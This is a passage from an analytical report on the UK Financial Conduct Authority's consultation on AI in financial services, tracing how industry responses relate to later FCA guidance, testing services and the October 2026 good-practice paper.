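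In its own summary of the joint response, FIA cautioned against an "overly prescriptive" framework. Firms can come to treat guidance as a rule. Suppose the FCA publishes an example in which a bank's staff check 500 of its AI assistant's answers every week. Other banks would not have to copy it, but a compliance officer whose bank checks 100 would have to explain the difference, and may decide it is easier to add 400 checks than to argue with a supervisor. If other banks did the same, 500 would become the industry standard, although the FCA never consulted on it. ICMA's members could reply that without any example, the second bank might not launch its assistant at all, or might launch it with no checks.

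In October 2026, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. Within two weeks, Latham & Watkins was advising firms to map their uses of AI against the examples and to have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations. Advice like this is how examples start to become requirements. Yet David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. If both are right, firms took on some of the burden of prescriptive rules without gaining much clarity. Neither is a neutral judge, since law firms earn fees from regulatory uncertainty.

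The risk probably depends on how the FCA writes its examples. Showing only one approved method would encourage firms to copy it. If the FCA gave several acceptable answers to the same problem, with the reasons for each, the second bank could use those reasons to defend its own approach.

### When the supplier controls the model

Suppose the supplier updates the model on a Sunday night and it starts giving false answers about missed payments on Monday, though nobody at the bank has changed anything. A senior manager is still responsible under the SM&CR, which requires one for every activity in a bank, but it is harder to say what that manager should have done.

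The manager could have insisted on a contract that required notice of updates or let the bank stay on a fixed version. Staff could have rerun the bank's tests after each change, sampled live answers and switched the assistant off when errors appeared, much as firms do with trading algorithms. A manager who arranged all this could fairly claim to have taken reasonable steps even though some customers got a wrong answer, but one who simply trusted the supplier could not. A firm can therefore assign responsibility for a model it does not control, provided that the responsible person controls how the firm uses it.

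This works less well if the supplier refuses those terms and there are few alternatives. The manager must then accept the risk or do without the model. Napier's idea of minimum standards would help here, though the company did not make this point. A small bank cannot make a large technology company give notice of updates, but if the FCA required every bank to obtain that notice, the supplier would have to offer it or lose the whole sector's business.

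The FCA has continued to place responsibility on the firm. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's concern about dependence on suppliers. A month later, *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported the FCA's reminder that a firm and its senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents. This makes clear who is responsible for errors, but not how much checking is enough. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, has called for clear guidance on how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply when firms delegate decisions to AI, and encouraged the FCA to provide practical supervisory guidance by the end of 2026.

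## How the FCA used the responses

The FCA described the Input Zone feedback mainly in the AI Sprint summary of 23 April 2025 and in a few sentences of Rusu's speech of 9 June 2025. The summary and the speech were both mainly about other subjects.

### The FCA's account of the feedback

In the Sprint summary, the FCA wrote that it was summarising feedback from the workshop "alongside the responses to the AI Input Zone". It then listed four themes and credited all of them to people who attended the Sprint:

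- Firms need to understand how existing rules apply to AI.
- Firms and consumers will not get the full benefits of AI unless they trust it.
- Regulators, government, firms, academics and model developers need to work together.
- Innovators need a safe place to test AI, and access to data.

The FCA's summary does not show whether Input Zone respondents raised the same themes as Sprint participants. At the Sprint, people worked in teams on topics the FCA had set, which tends to produce agreement. Input Zone respondents wrote separately, and the three published responses disagree about whether the FCA should set minimum standards for models. The FCA did not mention this disagreement in its summary.

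Sprint participants suggested that AI should "at least be held to as high standards as a human process". A bank could apply this by comparing its AI assistant's error rate with that of its call-centre staff. Participants also wanted common data standards, so that systems from different firms could work together.

In June, Rusu reported "strong support" for an approach based on outcomes and principles. She said the FCA had heard that a separate AI framework would not help "at this stage", and that firms wanted practical support in applying existing frameworks. She was probably referring to the Input Zone, which she had just described, although she had discussed the Sprint shortly before that. Her remarks are consistent with what FIA, FIA EPTA and ICMA wrote. She did not mention Napier AI's proposals for minimum standards and audits, which may have been a minority view.

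The FCA updated the Sprint summary as late as December 2025, but neither account includes a count or breakdown of responses, so readers cannot check the claim of "strong support".

The FCA gave much more detail about responses to its next AI exercise, a paper proposing a service called AI Live Testing. *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) counts 67 responses, slightly fewer than the 70 Rusu had mentioned in July. Regulated firms sent 15, and the other 52 came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations and others. The FCA named the 34 respondents who agreed to be named, and indicated whether "a few", "many" or "almost all" respondents had made a particular point. It could do much the same for the Input Zone, since the online form asked respondents what type of organisation they belonged to. Someone could also request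 the total number of Input Zone responses under the Freedom of Information Act, and that number alone would not reveal any confidential answer.

### Which later steps came from the Input Zone

The Input Zone may have influenced several steps the FCA took on AI in 2025. Below, the link to each step is described as "stated" if the FCA connected the step to the feedback, "plausible" if the step matches what respondents wanted but the FCA did not specifically credit them, and "absent" if the FCA relied on something else.

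The responses could plausibly have influenced the design of the **Supercharged Sandbox**, although the FCA credited "insights from the Sprint" for that. Respondents cannot have suggested the Sandbox itself, because Rusu had announced it in October 2024, before the questionnaire opened. In June 2025 the FCA opened applications and announced that the chip company Nvidia would provide tools and training. From October, firms could test early prototypes there, using computing power and datasets they might not be able to afford themselves. This partly addresses the shortage of money and data that Napier described at small firms.

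It is plausible that the Input Zone responses influenced AI Live Testing, which the FCA proposed in April 2025, about three months after the Input Zone closed. The service lets firms try finished AI systems on real customers or markets with the regulator's support. This fits a problem ICMA described, in which models never get past a firm's internal checks. Respondents to the Live Testing paper called this "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis". But the FCA did not mention the Input Zone when it summarised their feedback, and none of the three organisations with published Input Zone responses is among the 34 respondents it named.

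The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, though it said it might take more. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* describes early projects on debt resolution, financial advice and complaints, and names the FCA's technical partner as Advai, which had responded to the FCA's proposal. The service can give participating firms detailed help, but other firms have to wait for the FCA to publish what it learned, which it plans to do in early 2027.

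In her June speech, Rusu linked firms' wish for practical support to the AI Spotlight and announced an online collection of its projects, which users can filter by theme, such as explainability or fraud detection. She said people often asked her for examples of "what good looks like". The Spotlight was older than the feedback, so the link applies only to the online collection.

The repository only partly meets ICMA's request for worked examples of the rules. Innovators present their own work in the Spotlight, so a bank can learn what another company built, but not whether the FCA would consider the testing adequate.

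It is plausible that the FCA used the responses in preparing *Supporting AI, innovation, and growth in financial services* (2025), a joint letter with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 10 March 2025, the heads of the two regulators wrote to trade associations, inviting them to a roundtable on 9 May. They wanted to know where firms were uncertain about the rules and which areas of data protection and financial regulation firms needed more help with. They wrote that data protection and the Consumer Duty were among the top three regulatory constraints in the 2024 survey of firms, but did not mention the Input Zone.

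Six weeks later, in the Sprint summary, the FCA listed uncertainty about data protection among the issues participants had raised and presented the letter as a response to it. The FCA may have been responding to both the survey and these concerns. FIA and FIA EPTA, for example, had listed data protection as a barrier in their Input Zone response. But the survey alone would have been enough reason to write the letter.

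When the FCA wrote "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" on its website, it referred readers to its AI Update and its January 2025 letter to the Prime Minister, but not to the Input Zone. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard dates the webpage to September 2025. Out-Law News' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* called the page a reminder and pointed out that the AI Update was 18 months old.

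In June, Rusu had cited the feedback only as support for the same position. Her claim that engagement "formed" the approach conflicts with the date of the AI Update and with her statement in the same speech that the FCA would "continue to rely on our existing frameworks". If the responses changed anything in 2025, they changed the practical help the FCA offered.

### Whether firms got the clarity they wanted

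The Live Testing feedback shows that much of the uncertainty remained after the Input Zone closed. Respondents said it was unclear how financial rules applied to designing, validating and monitoring models. Almost all said that AI systems can give different results from identical inputs, and that it was hard to know how much testing was enough. They asked whether 90% accuracy was sufficient or 95% was needed, and whether a model had to match a human or do significantly better. The standard suggested at the Sprint, that a model be "at least" as good as a human, still leaves firms unsure how much better than a human it should be.

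A few respondents said that uncertainty about "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR was slowing decisions, because senior managers feared personal consequences. One firm said AI systems were expected to be perfect or nearly so, even when they already did better than a person could. Respondents also said outside suppliers might be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, which made it hard for a firm to explain a decision to its regulator.

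Most of these respondents were not regulated firms, and many sold AI or advice about it, so they had a commercial interest in some of their suggestions, such as more formal assurance of models. The complaint about "reasonable steps" is more convincing because respondents to the Bank of England and FCA's 2022 discussion paper had already made it.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach that left consumers and the financial system exposed to harm. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the SM&CR requires of senior managers when AI causes harm.

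The Committee and the industry therefore wanted similar guidance for different reasons. MPs worried that firms were using AI without understanding their duties, while many firms said they were not using it because they were unsure what the rules required. Both problems can exist at once, since a cautious bank may shelve a useful tool while a less careful competitor launches a bad one.

The FCA replied to the Committee in April 2026. It still opposed new rules but promised more guidance, according to the Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

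The industry disagreed on what the guidance should look like. In its response to the Mills Review, TheCityUK reported that members wanted "targeted clarity" on the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR, especially where unregulated technology companies were involved. Some members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others thought the FCA should clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

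### The Input Zone reopens

The FCA reopened the Input Zone from 14 May to 19 June 2026, giving respondents about five weeks, compared with nearly three months the first time. In an FCA blog post, Alex Smith, its head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, explained that the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year and wanted them to reflect what firms were currently doing.

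Smith listed four subjects the examples might cover:

- how firms oversee and govern AI
- how they test models and monitor the results
- how they treat customers fairly, including vulnerable ones
- how they explain decisions made with AI

The survey invited people to share use cases, describe barriers, point out where they needed more clarity and help the FCA understand new risks. Smith did not list the 2024 question about whether the rules were sufficient or needed to evolve, and he wrote in the same post that the FCA was "not going to introduce new regulations for AI".

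### The October 2026 paper

On 19 October 2026, four months after the second round closed, the FCA published its paper on good practice and areas for improvement. Latham & Watkins identifies three main subjects in it: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails). The first two correspond to subjects on Smith's list. Operational resilience was not on the list, but respondents to the Live Testing paper had asked the FCA to connect it with AI governance, for instance by having firms include AI failures in their disruption plans.

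The table compares the paper's main subjects with what the Input Zone's published respondents and the Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted in early 2025. It also lists other relevant FCA actions.

| Request or concern in early 2025 | A main subject of the October 2026 paper? | Other FCA action |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules (FIA and FIA EPTA) | Not applicable, as the paper explains existing rules | Repeated statements that it plans none |
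| Examples of the rules applied to real uses (ICMA) | Yes, the paper consists largely of examples | Spotlight repository, which shows projects |
| Clarity on who is responsible for AI risks (ICMA) | Yes | None specific to AI before 2026 |
| Guidance on consumer protection, with examples of best practice (Consumer Panel) | Yes | AI Update of 2024 |
| Risks from outside vendors (FIA and FIA EPTA) | Yes, in part | Expectations for technology providers on agentic AI |
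| A clearer scope for "AI", with generative AI treated separately (ICMA) | No | Separate page on agentic AI |
| Overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law (ICMA) | In part, through operational resilience | Roundtable with the ICO |
| Firms outside the regulators' rulebooks (ICMA) | No | Planned review of which activities it regulates |
| Minimum standards, audits and qualifications (Napier AI) | No | None |
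| An open dataset of money-laundering patterns (Napier AI) | No | Datasets for firms accepted into the Sandbox |
| International harmonisation (Napier AI, FIA and FIA EPTA) | No | Work with international standard-setting bodies |

ICMA got the most of what it wanted, although the paper came more than 20 months after the Input Zone closed. FIA and FIA EPTA avoided separate rules but got guidance they had thought unnecessary. Napier got the least, because the paper gives examples rather than a minimum standard that every model must meet.

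The paper covers senior managers' accountability, but at least one specialist still saw a problem in that area after its publication. Nearly two years after ICMA raised the subject, the lawyer David Rundle wrote in Investment Week that AI exposes a gap in this accountability.

The FCA has also partly addressed the problem of suppliers. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This may help a small bank negotiate with a supplier, because the bank can cite what the regulator expects of that supplier. But the FCA has much less power over a technology company it does not regulate than over the bank.

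That limit may change. The Mills Review left the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR unchanged, but A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* states that the FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months. Counting from the Mills Review's publication in July 2026, the FCA's review is due by about January 2027. It could also deal with ICMA's concern about firms outside the rulebooks.

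The 2024–2025 responses have only a plausible link to the October paper. The FCA says the paper's examples came from industry engagement, supervisory work and the AI Lab, and names Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. The Input Zone is part of the Lab, but the FCA reopened it in 2026 specifically to inform this work, so the second round is more likely to have shaped the paper. The Treasury Committee had also set a deadline, which the FCA met about ten weeks early. Respondents to the first round had asked for this kind of help, but so had respondents to the 2022 discussion paper, and the FCA did not provide it then.

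### From guidance to supervision

Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. Quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone thought insurers would need different controls for different uses of AI because it now affects so many parts of their business.

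The FCA (2026) has continued to publish examples, launching an online resource of real cases of AI adoption on 19 November 2026 to help firms spot trends and opportunities. Firms can use it for ideas, but the October paper is more useful for judging whether their controls are good enough.

Closer supervision could make firms less frank in future rounds of the Input Zone. Respondents to the Live Testing paper had wanted that service kept separate from ordinary supervision, and a small number of firms had asked for a "safe harbour" so that they could report failures and still be treated proportionately. The FCA drew on both Live Testing and supervisory work for the October paper. This does not mean it used any firm's test disclosures against that firm, but firms may want an assurance that it will not before they decide how much to admit in the next questionnaire.
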